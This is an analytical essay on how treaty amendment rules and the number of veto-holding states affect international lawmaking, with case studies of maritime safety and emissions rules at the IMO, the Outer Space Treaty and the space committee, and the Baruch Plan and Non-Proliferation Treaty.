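Under weighted voting, a state's power to block a change depends on its size. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007) describes how certain amendments to the rules of the International Monetary Fund bind every member, including dissenters, once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, approve. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so it can block such an amendment alone, while any other member would need allies.

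Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object first, so silence counts as acceptance. The last kind of rule requires no ratification, and the Montreal Protocol uses it to adjust its limits on listed chemicals.

In the survey, 54 per cent of the 491 amendment procedures let any single party block an amendment, and there was no trend away from such rules over time. But these rules are mostly found in small treaties. The median treaty had 8 parties where every state had to consent before an amendment took effect, and 38 where a majority could adopt an amendment and the minority could opt out. This fits a model by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in which the time and effort needed to reach a decision rise steeply with the number of members, and also rise with the share of them who must agree.

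Treaties with majority adoption and an opt-out had also changed more often, an average of 2.75 times, compared with 0.87 for treaties that required everyone's consent. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Nearly half of the majority procedures with an opt-out covered only technical annexes, which are less controversial than a treaty's main text. States may also have chosen an easier rule because they expected to make many changes.

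### The arithmetic of consent

Suppose each state agrees to a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If all *n* states must agree, the proposal passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

| States | Chance that all agree | Chance that at least two-thirds agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | more than 99.9% |
| 110 | 0.4% | more than 99.9% |

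If each state independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a change, each new veto holder multiplies the chance of unanimity by 0.95. The six states that joined the UN space committee in 2026 would therefore have cut that chance by about a quarter. For 110 states to have an even chance of agreeing unanimously, each would have to be 99.4 per cent likely to agree. Under a two-thirds rule, it would take 37 refusals to block the change, and only five or six would be expected if each state were 95 per cent likely to agree.

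The two-thirds rule is this safe only because most states are willing to agree. It can overcome a few holdouts but not widespread reluctance. If each state agrees with probability 0.6, the chance of reaching two-thirds falls from 34 per cent with 5 states to about 7 per cent with 110.

The assumption that states decide independently is the least realistic one here. Governments vote in blocs and watch their neighbours. Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, adds that working out a national position and getting a change ratified at home takes so much effort that states do it only when they expect others to. States therefore tend to accept or reject a change together, which makes unanimity much more likely than the table suggests. If the 110 states formed five blocs, each always voting as one, the chance of unanimous acceptance would be 77 per cent, the same as for five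 states. If all 110 voted together, it would be 95 per cent. The chance of a change passing under the majority rule would fall slightly, from near-certainty to the same 95 per cent, if all the states voted together.

Rivalry has the opposite effect. If one government refuses proposals because another likes them, refusals are spread across more proposals. If no two states ever refused the same proposal, 20 states that each refused one proposal in twenty would block every one. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the subject, but on most subjects blocs are probably common enough to make 0.4 per cent far too pessimistic for a body of 110 states.

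The probability of agreement also isn't fixed, because drafters can rewrite the text until no state objects. Vetoes may therefore lead to weak amendments more often than to failed ones. A state with a veto can also use it to demand something unrelated, so even a state that has no objection to the proposal might block it.

### Two versions of the safety-of-life-at-sea convention

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) offers an unusually good comparison because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, changed rules on the same subject under two different procedures. According to IMO's *Conventions*, the 1960 version of SOLAS entered into force in 1965, and states adopted amendments to it in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. Each needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of the six received it.

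In 1974 states gave up on those amendments and adopted a new convention that included all of them. They also changed the procedure for most of the technical annexes. An amendment now takes effect after two years, or after a different period of at least one year if the IMO's safety committee sets one. It fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

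Just over a third of parties can block an amendment under either rule, but under the old rule they only had to do nothing, and under the new one they have to object. Inattention therefore no longer blocks amendments, and the 1960 convention's record suggests that it had been a large part of the problem.

According to the IMO, amendments since then have usually taken 18 to 24 months to enter into force. Dates in the UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) show some longer waits. An amendment adopted in May 2014 took effect in January 2016, after 19 months, but one adopted in May 2016 took 43 months and two adopted in June 2017 took 30. These last three all took effect in January 2020. The longer waits came from the IMO's decision to bring in most SOLAS changes on common dates four years apart, not from a shortage of acceptances.

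Tacit acceptance met more resistance over a more ambitious change. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set an emissions standard for ships' fuel and charge ships that missed it. They planned to add it to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, which also allows tacit acceptance. When they met to adopt it that October, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

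*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the procedure mattered because the draft's fixed dates assumed the 16-month tacit period. Explicit acceptance could have delayed the draft well beyond those dates or stopped it for good. Members never voted on which procedure to use. After Saudi Arabia called for an adjournment, they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* points out that a vote for adoption might not have settled the matter either, since states with more than half of the registered tonnage could still have objected afterwards.

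The IMO did not vote on the framework in December 2026 either. Most members supported it, including the European Union's states, China and Brazil, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Members will instead negotiate a weaker text in April 2027, and the rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that Arsenio Dominguez, the organisation's secretary-general, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to carry out later.

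None of the opponents had a formal veto. In 2025 they had a majority for delay, but in 2026 the members' preference for consensus was enough to hold up the change. Counting veto holders from the treaty text alone can therefore understate how many states can block a change, especially when the change is expensive and the objectors are powerful.

### Ways round a blocked amendment

States that cannot amend a treaty have several other routes, and each changes who can block.

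States can write a separate implementing agreement instead of amending a treaty, as they did for the seabed in 1994. The new agreement needs only the ratifications that its own terms specify, so uninterested parties to the original treaty cannot delay it by doing nothing. An optional protocol is similar but adds duties for the states that want them. A 1997 protocol added MARPOL's annex on air pollution, which the Net-Zero Framework would amend, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005, so this route can also be slow.

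Reinterpretation can change a treaty's effect without changing its text. Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that establishes such agreement. For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members for most decisions, but in practice the Council does not count an abstention as a veto. The International Court of Justice accepted that reading in 1971. This weakened the veto slightly without an amendment, which the permanent members could have blocked. Reinterpretation works only while nobody with influence contests the new reading, and it cannot easily create a detailed new duty.

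Non-binding guidelines don't need ratification, but if a consensus body writes them, any member can still block them. The 1988 Basel accord on bank capital avoided both problems. A small group of central banks and regulators agreed on it, and many other countries later adopted its standards in their own law.

That was also an example of a smaller club. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention allows some parties to modify a treaty among themselves, within the limits described earlier. States can also act outside the treaty. The European Union, for example, has its own rules on the fuel used by ships that call at its ports. A club like this works best when its members control something outsiders need, such as access to a large market.

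Some states may turn to courts instead. After the December 2026 talks, Tuvalu's foreign minister said island states were willing to take their fight elsewhere, such as to the International Court of Justice. A court can clarify what existing law requires but cannot write a fuel standard.

### The price of easy amendment

If treaties were always easy to amend, governments would have to judge them by everything they might become. In January 1982, during negotiations on the Law of the Sea Convention, President Reagan set conditions for American support. One was that no amendment should come into force without the approval of the participating states, including, for the United States, the consent of the Senate (Reagan Library, 1982). In July, after negotiators had adopted the text, Reagan rejected its seabed provisions. His reasons included amendments that could bind the United States without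 its approval, but also the decision-making process and compulsory transfers of private technology (Reagan Library, 1982). We therefore cannot tell whether the amendment rule alone would have kept the country out.

Weaker states have the same worry but are less able to win special terms. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. They see the right to leave as insurance for weak states against later changes. If so, an organisation with an easy amendment rule may attract members only if it also makes leaving easier.

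States can also remain in a treaty and ignore rules they never accepted. Helfer argues that binding states without their consent puts everyone under the same rule but risks worsening noncompliance, since international law has few means of enforcement. The UN Secretariat once suggested that some treaties should enter into force automatically for every state that had not voted against them or opted out, and governments objected strongly.

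Helfer doesn't think the trade-off is inevitable. Where a state gains by following a rule whatever other states do, imposing the rule does little to reduce compliance. Ship safety rules come fairly close to this case, because a ship that meets the common standard can enter ports around the world without trouble. An emissions charge is different because a shipowner who escapes it saves money. This difference is probably one reason members accepted the tacit procedure for decades and then fought over it in 2025.

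Negotiators seem to have understood the danger of majority amendment. Only 6 per cent of the procedures in the environmental survey let a majority change a treaty without giving the minority an opt-out. Most of these made dissenters leave the treaty. The few that could bind dissenters against their will mostly covered minor matters, and the treaties that let a majority impose serious new duties this way had never been amended.

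## Outer space: two drafting powers, then consensus among 110 states

On paper, the Outer Space Treaty is fairly easy to amend. Under Article XV, any party can propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for the parties that have accepted it. With 116 parties, that requires 59 acceptances, and no state has a veto. Yet the parties have never amended the treaty, and the UN space committee, COPUOS, has not produced a new treaty since 1979.

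### How two governments wrote the treaty

Few states could reach orbit in the 1960s, but the negotiation was also small because the leading powers wanted it that way. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025) shows from diplomatic records that American officials wanted a smaller forum for space because the first UN conference on the law of the sea, attended by 90 states in 1958, had been chaotic. Washington and Moscow spent months that year bargaining over who would sit on a temporary committee, and settled on 18 states. The stated criterion was scientific capacity. The Soviet Union also wanted as many seats for its allies as the West had, and when it didn't get them, the Eastern bloc boycotted the committee until 1962.

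In December 1961, Chad, Mongolia, Morocco and Sierra Leone joined the committee, which was by then permanent, after frantic private talks. Moscow rejected Nigeria during those talks, less than 36 hours before the vote, and officials had to add Sierra Leone's name by hand to draft resolutions that had already been printed.

The treaty began as a declaration of principles, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1963. The Soviet Union had wanted a binding text that would keep private companies out of space and forbid spy satellites. It dropped both bans and accepted a non-binding declaration. In return, the United States agreed that governments would have to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. Diplomats from the two countries negotiated these terms in private for about six months, and agreed to oppose any amendment they had not both approved. Adlai Stevenson,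 the American ambassador, nevertheless told the Assembly's First Committee that the declaration had come about "not by secret agreement reached behind closed doors".

In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The Americans accepted the wider scope, and NASA advised them to accept the Soviet wording on harmful contamination as well. The Soviet Union gave up its demand that any country hosting one power's tracking stations offer the same facilities to the others, and the final text requires states only to consider such requests. The two sides compromised on Moon bases, which each must open to the other's visitors, but on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice.

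Other governments had little chance to change the text. The Americans briefed Britain, Canada and Australia first, then a wider circle of friendly members. Neither bloc consulted Chad, India, Morocco or Sierra Leone, which saw drafts only in committee. India wanted a complete ban on military uses of space and binding rules against contamination. Its delegate, Krishna Rao, brought a full treaty draft to the committee in July 1966, but Lebanon's representative persuaded him not to submit it, for fear of upsetting the two powers' cooperation.

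The *New York Times* printed the finished treaty on 9 December 1966, four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy. The First Committee received the text on 15 December and approved it the next day, and the General Assembly approved it on 19 December. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, just over seven months after the two drafts appeared.

Any of the committee's 28 members could in principle have stopped this, since the committee already worked by consensus. In practice, a state had to be in the room to object, because the chair announced a decision "unless I hear any objection". The two powers often fixed meetings a few weeks ahead and moved them between New York and Geneva, which was hard on small delegations. Chad missed all the 1966 sessions, and Sierra Leone missed half of the legal subcommittee's meetings that year. Poorer states that did attend had reasons to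 keep quiet, because they had the most to lose from a delay in getting any law at all and many depended on the powers for trade or aid.

This history qualifies the claim that the treaty was easy to conclude because few states could launch. Two states did most of the bargaining, and both had something to gain because neither could be sure in 1966 who would reach the Moon first. But they also controlled who else took part. The space lawyer Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel thought it was perhaps good that governments seemed so little aware of the interests at stake, because otherwise the treaty might not have been so broad or so widely ratified. Van Eijk partly agrees, but objects that the excluded states' concerns about weapons and the environment went unanswered. The records come largely from Western archives, so American and British motives are better documented than Soviet ones. We also cannot determine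 from these records whether a more open negotiation would have produced a stronger treaty or none.

### Four more treaties in twelve years

The committee went on to draft four more treaties, all adopted by consensus.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 116 |
| Agreement on rescuing astronauts | 1968 | 100 |
| Convention on liability for damage | 1972 | 100 |
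| Convention on registering space objects | 1975 | 76 |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | 17 |

The first four figures come from the Secure World Foundation's *Growth of Committee membership and universalisation of the five United Nations treaties* (2025). The number of parties to the Moon Agreement fell to 17 when Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed the agreement. France and India signed but did not ratify it.

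The main obstacle was Article 11, under which the Moon and its resources are the "common heritage of mankind". The parties promise to set up an international system to manage the extraction of those resources when it is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly. The same idea was dividing negotiators in the talks on seabed minerals at the time. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts, lobbied against the agreement, arguing that no company would invest on such terms, and the government did not sign it. The Soviet Union had also resisted the common-heritage language for much of the 1970s.

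The number of states doesn't explain this failure very well. The committee had 47 members by then and still agreed on a text, but the states able to go to the Moon refused to ratify it. Consensus may have hidden the problem, because a delegation could let the text pass without committing its government to anything. Ratifying put future profits at risk only for states with a space programme.

### More launchers, operators and members

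By the time the Moon Agreement opened for signature, Britain, China and Japan had joined the original three states that had launched satellites on their own rockets. India and Israel brought the total to eight by 1989, and Iran, North Korea and South Korea have since brought it to eleven. Some counts reach about fourteen by listing Russia, Ukraine and the European Space Agency separately. The committee has grown at an uneven pace.

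| Year (end) | Members of the space committee |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 28 |
| 1979 | 47 |
| 1989 | 53 |
| 1999 | 61 |
| 2009 | 69 |
| 2019 | 95 |
| 2026 | 110 |

The committee has gained 41 members since 2009, almost as many as in the fifty years before. The powers once worked to keep it small, but established members now help others to join. UNOOSA's *General Assembly 80th Session* (2025) lists the four draft decisions to admit the six newest members, all co-sponsored by Austria, Germany and Spain. The Bahamas, Kyrgyzstan, Serbia and Uganda applied in June 2026.

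Firms have changed who can act in space more than new states have. Companies took part early on. The American telephone company AT&T owned the Telstar communications satellite that NASA launched in 1962, but governments then ran every launch. Today more than a dozen companies, most of them American or Chinese, have put satellites into orbit on their own rockets, and by 2025 one of them, SpaceX, operated more than half of all working satellites.

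The United States and China made more than four-fifths of the world's orbital launches in 2024, so the critical group for a rule about rockets may be no larger than it was in 1966, though China has replaced the Soviet Union in it. A rule about collisions has to cover many more operators, but because SpaceX operates such a large share of satellites, a handful of licensing governments could still regulate most of them.

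### What states did instead of amending

*Governing Outer Space* (Ely Sandler, Belfer Center, 2025) argues that amending the Outer Space Treaty would take an implausible consensus among more than 110 parties. Legally, a majority is enough, but an amendment on orbital debris would achieve little if it bound only 59 states without rockets. In practice, it would need the acceptance of the main launching states, which have preferred alternatives to amendment.

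The space committee set up a working group on the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2010, and in June 2019 the full committee, with 92 members, adopted 21 voluntary guidelines. They deal with matters such as sharing orbital data, checking for possible collisions and limiting debris. Agreement took nine years even though the guidelines are not binding. They are also much more specific than the Outer Space Treaty, which sets out general principles in 17 short articles, and detailed texts take longer to negotiate. Officials at several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the costs and benefits before following a guideline, so the guidelines probably work best where following them costs an operator little.

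A second route bypassed the committee. In October 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. By December 2025, 59 states had signed. The accords endorse "safety zones", areas around a lunar site where others are asked to coordinate to avoid interference. They also treat the extraction of resources as compatible with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space. Russia and China object that safety zones would amount to appropriation, and several developing countries object that the accords allow private mining without any duty to share the benefits. These objections could not block the accords, which need agreement only from the states that sign. However, the accords do not cover China or Russia, which are planning a joint lunar base.

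National laws need even less agreement. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they recover from space. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan have followed. In 2020 NASA awarded contracts to buy lunar soil from companies including the Japanese firm ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary. Supporters see these steps as evidence of an emerging customary rule that mining is not appropriation. Sandler thinks the practice is still too narrow and disputed for that. Krasner's difficulty with tariffs recurs here because the American government can describe its law as an application of Article II, while critics see it as abandoning the norm itself.

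The last substitute is a pledge by individual states. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, five months after a Russian test had left more than 1,500 trackable fragments in orbit. More than thirty states have since made the same promise, and in December 2022 the General Assembly called on all others to do so, by 155 votes to 9. Of the four states that have destroyed a satellite in such a test, only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

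### The session of June 2026

Most of these substitutes do not need consensus in the space committee, and the June 2026 session showed why states might want to avoid it. According to Martinez, members could not agree on a work plan for the next round of sustainability guidelines, on recommendations for sharing data about objects in orbit, or on a UN space summit in 2027 to mark the treaty's sixtieth anniversary. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed settling the summit question between sessions through a silence procedure, under which a decision passes unless a member objects by a deadline.

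The session also ended without an agreed report, and so without an agenda for 2027. The committee therefore asked Italy, its chair for 2026 and 2027, to consult members and seek agreement on an agenda at the General Assembly session in October 2026. The Assembly can decide by vote, so in principle it could overrule a single objector, but it has tended to avoid voting on space. In 2023, for example, its Fourth Committee passed the annual space resolution without a vote, according to United Nations records. The rivalry also extends to the Assembly. In October 2025, Russia and five other states proposed their own space resolution alongside the one from the committee's chair.

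Martinez names three causes of the committee's troubles: tension between the major space powers, the growth in membership, and the UN's shortage of money. The case for tension between the major powers is the strongest, since the United States and China took opposite sides in the dispute over the term "developing countries".

The evidence for membership growth as a cause is more mixed. Martinez sees a wider range of motives and capabilities among members than ten years ago, which fits the theory and may partly explain the slow pace of work on the guidelines. But the committee stopped producing treaties after 1979, when it had 47 members, and most of its growth came later. It adopted the sustainability guidelines when it had 92 members. The 18 that joined by 2026 could have made the difference only if some of them objected, and Martinez doesn't name any that did. Many members take little part.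 Van Eijk calculates that in an average year since 2009, 19 per cent of members have been absent and another 27 per cent have said nothing.

The UN is short of cash because some member states pay their dues late or not at all. The shortage has cut meetings and delayed translations, and some documents reached delegates only on the last afternoon of the June session. Delegates who don't work in English had very little time to check the draft report before they were asked to adopt it. Of the three causes, only this one bears directly on the report. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in 1964 the committee approved its report without French or Spanish versions, although France and Mexico objected.

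The committee's growth and its shortage of money also make each other worse. Members could speak for up to four minutes in the general debate and three on each other item. If all 110 had used their full time on all 18 items, the speeches would have taken about 100 hours, but the session had only 14 meetings, or about 42 hours at the usual three hours each. Under the same limits, the 24 members of 1959 would have needed about 22 hours. A larger committee can still work if it delegates more, and members are considering holding shorter sessions and doing more work between sessions. But they remain firmly committed to consensus, which growth strains more than any other part of the system.

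### A conference of the parties

Sandler's remedy is a regular conference of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty, like the annual climate conferences. Such a conference agrees on what a treaty's existing words mean without amending them, so the parties would reinterpret the treaty regularly. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference could count as agreements between the parties on how to read their treaty.

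For space, Sandler would start with matters on which states nearly agree and leave mining and weapons for later. Article IX requires each party to act with "due regard" for the interests of the others but doesn't define the phrase. A conference could decide that due regard includes removing a satellite from a crowded orbit at the end of its life, which would make a voluntary guideline part of a binding duty. It could also define the standard of care that operators owe one another. At present, a state whose satellite is damaged in orbit must prove fault, which is almost impossible without such a standard.

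Sandler also sets out the objections. A conference that works by consensus lets any one state block agreement, even a state with no space programme acting for unrelated reasons, and climate conferences have often produced weak texts because of this. Experts and diplomats might dominate the talks, leaving out the companies and research groups that carry out much of the space activity. The large powers might also stay away, as governments in general are retreating from multilateral bodies. Sandler replies that climate law has still developed a great deal since 1992, while space law has hardly changed since 1967.

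That answer is fair, but the proposal has a more basic problem. Sandler would create the conference through an Article XV amendment, which would need a majority to take effect and would bind only the states that accepted it. The model clause also rules out adding to the parties' obligations. States that wanted binding interpretations could already agree on them in any forum, so the lack of a conference is probably not what stops them.

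The Secure World Foundation's figures suggest that the existing committee might be a workable place for parties to agree on how to read the space treaties. In May 2025, 86 of its then 104 members were parties to the Outer Space Treaty. The overlap is closest for the registration convention, with 68 of the convention's 76 parties on the committee. If the other eight joined, all the parties could agree there on how to read the convention, so a larger committee would help in this respect. But it would also include members that are not parties, and under consensus they too could object. The Gambia and Honduras, which took seats in 2026, had signed the Outer Space Treaty by May 2025 but not ratified it.

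### Then and now

| | January 1967 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States that had launched a satellite themselves | 3 | 11 |
| Countries that had operated a satellite | 6 | More than 80 |
| Companies launching their own rockets to orbit | 0 | More than a dozen |
| Members of the space committee | 28 | 110 |
| Parties to the Outer Space Treaty | 0 (just opened for signature) | 116 |
| Time taken to agree on a major text | 7 months, from drafts to signature | 9 years, for the 2019 guidelines |
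| Amendments to the treaty | None | None |

The early period was slower than it looks from the seven months alone. The 1966 drafts repeated most of the 1963 declaration, on which the committee had begun legal work in 1962, so the treaty took closer to five years in all.

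## Nuclear materials: an unamended core treaty with rules added around it

In 1946, when the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, its government tried and failed to secure international rules for them. If agreement is easiest while few actors have a technology, that attempt should have had a very good chance of success.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states. Much of it came from an earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which is described in AI Safety Fundamentals' collection of excerpts, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Under the plan, a UN authority would own and run all the mining, refining and production of material that can fuel a bomb. It would also license, inspect and supply fuel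 to national power plants. Baruch added penalties for states that broke the rules, and insisted that no Security Council member could veto them. The United States would give up its weapons once the controls were in place.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons and then work out controls. At the time, a ban would have disarmed only the United States. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while American weapons still existed. Neither country stopped work in the meantime, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American plant that enriched uranium for weapons.

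The commission approved its report on 30 December 1946, after 28 weeks and 82 meetings by TIME magazine's count. Ten states voted in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable that the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that day, Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the UN Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should have come first. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

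Soviet delegates also complained that the United States would dominate the control agency "through the voting majority", according to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. The vote of ten to none helps explain the complaint. Nine of the ten states had no bomb, but the Soviet Union expected them to side with Washington on whether to punish it.

The number of capable states may not have mattered much. Soviet files in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. If they did not, better terms might not have helped. Baruch was also a rigid negotiator. According to TIME's *Atomic Age*, he seemed to take the slightest suggested change as an outrage.

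Still, the case fits Rabitz's theory that agreement is hardest when one side has nearly all of a technology. The Soviet Union had no bomb for the United States to bargain away, and it had a strong reason to catch up before giving anything up. The military analyst Paul Scharre, writing in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, says arms control was easier in the Cold War because there were only two great powers. There were two great powers in 1946 as well, but only one had the bomb. The claim that agreement is easier with fewer capable states therefore needs a lower limit, since a single capable state has no equal to bargain with.

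### How two co-chairs wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Five states had nuclear weapons by August 1967, as President Johnson noted in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967). Many more could have followed. About fifty had nuclear reactors, which produce plutonium as they run, according to a once-confidential history of the talks by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons aimed to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at five.

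States negotiated the treaty in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. France never took its seat, so 17 attended, as the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament* (1966) records. The United States and the Soviet Union were permanent co-chairs. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet co-chair accepted that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity, but saw no problem with the co-chairs sending their text to the General Assembly themselves. That route removed the veto that the other fifteen states had in the committee.

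Each superpower presented a draft treaty in 1965. They disagreed mainly over West Germany. Washington had proposed a NATO force with jointly owned nuclear weapons, and Moscow would accept no treaty that allowed it. By the summer of 1966, ACDA had concluded that the force would not be created. That autumn the two foreign ministers agreed that the treaty should state only what it prohibited. By December their negotiators had tentatively settled the first two articles, under which nuclear-weapon states would not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and other states would not make or acquire them.

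The American government had told its allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording. West Germany's chancellor responded by publicly attacking William Foster, the chief American negotiator. To calm the allies, Washington wrote down its own interpretations of the treaty, including that American weapons could stay on German soil. Foster gave these to the Soviet side, which neither endorsed nor rejected them. ACDA believed that a rejection would have wrecked the treaty.

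On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs submitted separate but identical drafts, because the Soviet Union would not submit a joint one. Both drafts left out the article on safeguards, the inspections that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The European Community's nuclear agency, Euratom, already inspected its own members, and Moscow dismissed this as inspection by allies. The compromise allowed states, individually or together, to make agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspection body founded in 1957. Both co-chairs understood this to include Euratom, though the text did not name it. They submitted complete drafts, again separate but identical, on 18 January 1968, and a joint draft on 11 March.

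### What the other states won and which stayed out

The draft treaty grew from eight articles to eleven between August 1967 and January 1968. One delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1968) that the changes came very largely from proposals made in the committee. Mexico's suggestions led to stronger wording on peaceful nuclear energy and to an article on regional nuclear-free zones. Swedish suggestions allowed a majority of parties to call a review conference every five years, and added an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament to the article that commits all parties to negotiate in good faith. Italy, West Germany and Japan had objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final text provided for a conference after 25 years to decide on its extension.

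The co-chairs refused to commit to specific steps. India wanted all states to stop producing material for weapons, and Romania wanted a commitment to achieve nuclear disarmament as soon as possible. Brazil asked for the right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, but the co-chairs held that nobody could tell these from weapons. They also kept protection against nuclear attack out of the treaty and instead offered a Security Council resolution that added nothing to existing obligations.

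The number of states began to matter when the draft treaty reached the General Assembly, which then had 124 members. On 13 May 1968 the co-chairs estimated that only 60 to 80 delegations would support the resolution as it stood. They warned a Latin American group about the danger of opening the negotiations to 124 states, and agreed between themselves on what they called "cosmetic changes", including a few small changes to the treaty such as Mexican wording on peaceful explosions. The Assembly approved the resolution on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and 62 states signed the treaty on 1 July.

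The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. Italy and West Germany had wanted to require ratification by states with advanced nuclear industries as well. The American and Soviet co-chairs of the negotiations refused, so those states could not delay the treaty by staying out. But Moscow withheld its own ratification, which the treaty required, until West Germany was about to sign.

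Several of the most capable states did not join the treaty at first. France said it would behave as if it were a party, but did not join until 1992, the same year as China. South Africa joined in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. India, Israel and Pakistan never have. So the early agreement covered three of the five nuclear-armed states, but few of the states most likely to build weapons next.

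Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and only three of those acquired them after 1970, according to the AI Safety Fundamentals collection. In 1960 John F. Kennedy worried that as many as 20 states might have them by the end of 1964. Alliances with the United States also gave many governments a reason not to acquire nuclear weapons. But if the treaty helped limit their spread, the number of capable actors is partly a result of the regime, not simply a cause of it.

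### Article VIII and its growing number of vetoes

The Soviet draft of 1965 would have let a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-armed ones, amend the treaty for everyone. Non-nuclear states disliked both the nuclear-armed parties' veto and the prospect of being bound by new duties they had not accepted. West Germany proposed giving the same veto to every party with a reactor. The co-chairs rejected that, but eventually extended the veto to parties on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees the agency. The veto was therefore partly a concession to the industrial states that had forgone nuclear weapons.

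Under Article VIII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, any party may propose an amendment, and the depositaries must call a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. A majority of all the parties must approve the amendment, including every nuclear-weapon party and every other party that is on the IAEA board when the depositaries circulate the proposal. The amendment enters into force once a majority that meets the same conditions has ratified it, and it binds only the parties that ratify.

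With 191 parties, a majority is 96, but the vetoes are harder to overcome. The board had 25 members in 1968 and has 35 now. All five nuclear-weapon parties normally sit on it. India and Pakistan sometimes do too, but they have no veto because they are not parties to the treaty. About 33 to 35 states can therefore each block an amendment. The board's growth added about ten potential vetoes without any change to the treaty's text. If each board member independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would have fallen from 28 to 17 per cent. As before, bloc voting would make the true figures higher.

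The parties have never amended the treaty. Their most important later decision, to extend it indefinitely in 1995, did not require an amendment. Article X required only a majority, so no nuclear-weapon party or board member had a veto.

### Rules that grew around the treaty

Article III obliges non-nuclear parties to accept safeguards but leaves the details to agreements with the IAEA. Adrian Fisher, the American negotiator, pointed out in January 1968 that the agency could therefore change its safeguards system without a treaty amendment. Officials drafted the detailed rules after states had signed the treaty and had to get the agency's board to approve them, as VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019) explains. Each non-nuclear party declares its nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors check that none has gone missing.

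That system was poor at finding material or plants that a government had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been secretly working on a bomb while they visited its declared sites. The agency could fix some of these weaknesses under its existing powers, and in May 1997 its board approved a model *Additional Protocol* to address the rest. States that accept the protocol declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice.

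Each state decides for itself whether to conclude such a protocol, so none can block it for the others. More than 140 have done so. But Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not, and Iran, which signed in 2003, stopped applying its protocol in 2021. A rule that each state accepts separately avoids the veto but may miss the states that most concern the others. (The IAEA is also the model for several proposals for an international AI agency.)

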